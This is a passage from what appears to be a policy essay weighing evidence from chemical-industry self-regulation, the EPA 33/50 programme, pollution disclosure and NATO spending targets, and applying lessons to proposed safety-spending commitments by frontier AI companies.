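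The chemical industry later made Responsible Care stricter. By 2002, according to The Duke Chronicle, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's results therefore apply to the scheme's first seven years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective schemes face a threat from government or campaigners and have someone impartial to judge compliance.

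Other voluntary programmes had similar trouble. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine studies and found the participants' performance disappointing. Darnall thought weak goals were part of the reason, since specific and challenging goals lead to better results.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. Each company chose its own contribution and could refuse to join, miss its goal or drop out without penalty. The main reward for taking part was good publicity.

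In its final record of the programme, EPA (1999) counted 1,294 participants among 10,167 eligible companies. These participants made up only 13 percent of eligible companies but had produced more than 60 percent of the 1988 releases. National releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of target. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64 percent and the other companies by 40 percent. Of the 779 participants whose goals EPA could measure, 186 missed them.

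The difference between 64 and 40 percent makes the programme look effective. But EPA also published the releases for 1990, just before it sent the first invitations, and these imply the following average reductions per year:

| Period | Participants | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the programme | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 1990–1995, during the programme | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| 1995–1996, after the programme | 10.4% | 11.0% |

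Participants were already cutting releases three times as fast as the other group before they were asked to. Both groups sped up during the programme, the participants by about 4 percentage points a year and the others by about 5. This comparison is crude, because participants may have used up their easiest cuts early, in which case even a small acceleration would have taken real effort. But the programme clearly can't have caused the whole gap between the two groups.

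Congress's auditors raised the same problem while the programme was still running. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that 40 percent of the reductions reported by then predated the programme, and that 26 percent came from companies that had not joined. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. EPA replied in its final record that releases of the other 15 had also fallen by half.

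Later researchers tried to isolate the programme's effect with statistics and disagreed. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect. (The two Khannas are different economists.)

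Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a participant. EPA recognised a whole company even if only one of its factories took part. Suppose a company has ten factories of equal size, and the one that joined cuts its releases by 60 percent while the others cut theirs by 40 percent. The company's total falls by 42 percent, so company-level data would show a difference of 2 points, while factory-level data would show 20. Bi and Khanna did find a weaker effect with company-level data.

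Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities within 197 participating companies. From 1991 to 1995, releases fell by 46.3 percent at the 126 facilities that had made their own commitments and by 42.8 percent at the 1,908 that hadn't. This comparison has the opposite weakness. If a chief executive's pledge led to cuts at every facility, those without their own commitments would have reduced releases too, and the pledge would seem to have had no effect.

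To check, Vidovic and Khanna repeated the analysis with 8,583 facilities, including many whose owners had not joined, and still found no effect. They also applied Bi and Khanna's statistical method to their own data and could not reproduce the benefit. The choice of comparison group therefore explains only part of the dispute, which remains open.

Some evidence suggests that the programme changed how factories operated. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* found that participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. The threat of regulation seems to have encouraged factories to join. Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies in which factories that had faced more inspections or penalties under air pollution law were more likely to participate.

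### What public pollution figures did

Only the Toxics Release Inventory made these arguments possible. Since 1987, federal law has required factories above a certain size to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, whether or not they have pledged to cut their releases. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency looks for errors, contacts factories about suspicious figures and can take enforcement action against those that don't comply.

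National releases of pollution fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1999, according to *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*. Companies were legally required to disclose their pollution but not to reduce it, so many policymakers concluded that publicity alone had caused the fall.

Share prices provide some support. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the figures became public later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors may have seen high releases as a sign of future lawsuits or wasted materials. A fall in the share price gives managers a reason to cut emissions whether or not they have promised to.

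In a study of oil refineries, the economist Linda Bui found that disclosure may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not the only cause. Factories also faced tighter rules on other pollutants, and equipment that removes one pollutant often removes others too.

Some of the reported reductions may not have been real. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors. Large reported drops did not always match similar drops in the readings. GAO had also found it hard to tell whether the reported reductions were valid and permanent.

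Publishing a total can also lead organizations to put effort in the wrong place. When EPA added more chemicals to the list, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large companies reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. A factory that releases 10,000 fewer pounds of a mild solvent and 100 more pounds of a potent poison will report a lower total. An AI developer could similarly report a larger safety budget by expanding the team that filters rude answers, even while shrinking the one that studies loss of control.

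### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The same few conditions recur in these cases:

| Condition | NATO | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | 33/50 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Yes | Codes of practice, but no common measure of results | Yes, pounds of 17 chemicals | No |
| Regular, comparable figures | Every year | Pollution only, because of a separate law | Every year, by law | No, only isolated figures such as Anthropic's |
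| Numerical target | 2 percent of GDP | None | 33 and 50 percent cuts | None for the industry |
| Credible outside threat | Russia, and American pressure | Public anger and possible regulation | Existing and expected pollution rules | Some state laws, but little prospect of a federal one |
| Penalty for members that fail | None | Expulsion, never used | None | None in the White House accord |

NATO's members all reached their target without formal penalties, so penalties are not always necessary. But they faced a war in Europe and risked losing an ally they could not do without. Responsible Care's members faced a much weaker threat, had no target and no real penalties, and did no better than non-members. Penalties probably matter more when the outside threat is weak.

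Governments or frontier AI companies could establish a shared definition of safety spending and regular figures fairly quickly if they wanted to. Dean and Larsen have already proposed categories for compute and a reporting schedule. A threat of regulation would be harder to create, since no state requires a level of safety spending and the president has promised not to hold the industry back.

Sanctions would be easiest to add through the auditors that the White House accord requires, who currently report to a committee of each company's board. The nuclear institute had more influence over its members partly because it could take a bad finding to a regulator with the power to close a plant. CAISSI, the small federal centre that tests AI models, would need far more money and legal authority to act as such a regulator. Like nuclear power, frontier AI involves only a handful of companies, which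 are much easier to monitor than 1,500.

### Where the comparison fails

A factory that halves its mercury releases directly reduces harm, and off-site monitoring can confirm the reduction. Safety spending is only an input, so a developer could double it and learn nothing useful, or make an important discovery while spending little. NATO's guideline also measures an input, but armed forces have long experience of buying tanks, while nobody yet knows what to fund to get a reliable way of controlling highly capable AI.

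When Russia becomes more dangerous, NATO members want to spend more on defence, as the guideline recommends. A greater threat from a rival instead makes an AI developer want to build better models faster, which takes chips that safety research also needs.

AI models also become obsolete much faster than armies, sometimes within four months. NATO's members took 11 years to reach their target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. If AI developers took as long to reach a target for safety spending, most of the models the money was meant to make safe would be out of use by then.

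Researchers studying an AI target would also have far fewer companies to compare. King and Lenox could compare members with well over a thousand other companies, and the 33/50 studies covered thousands of factories, but only six companies signed the White House accord.
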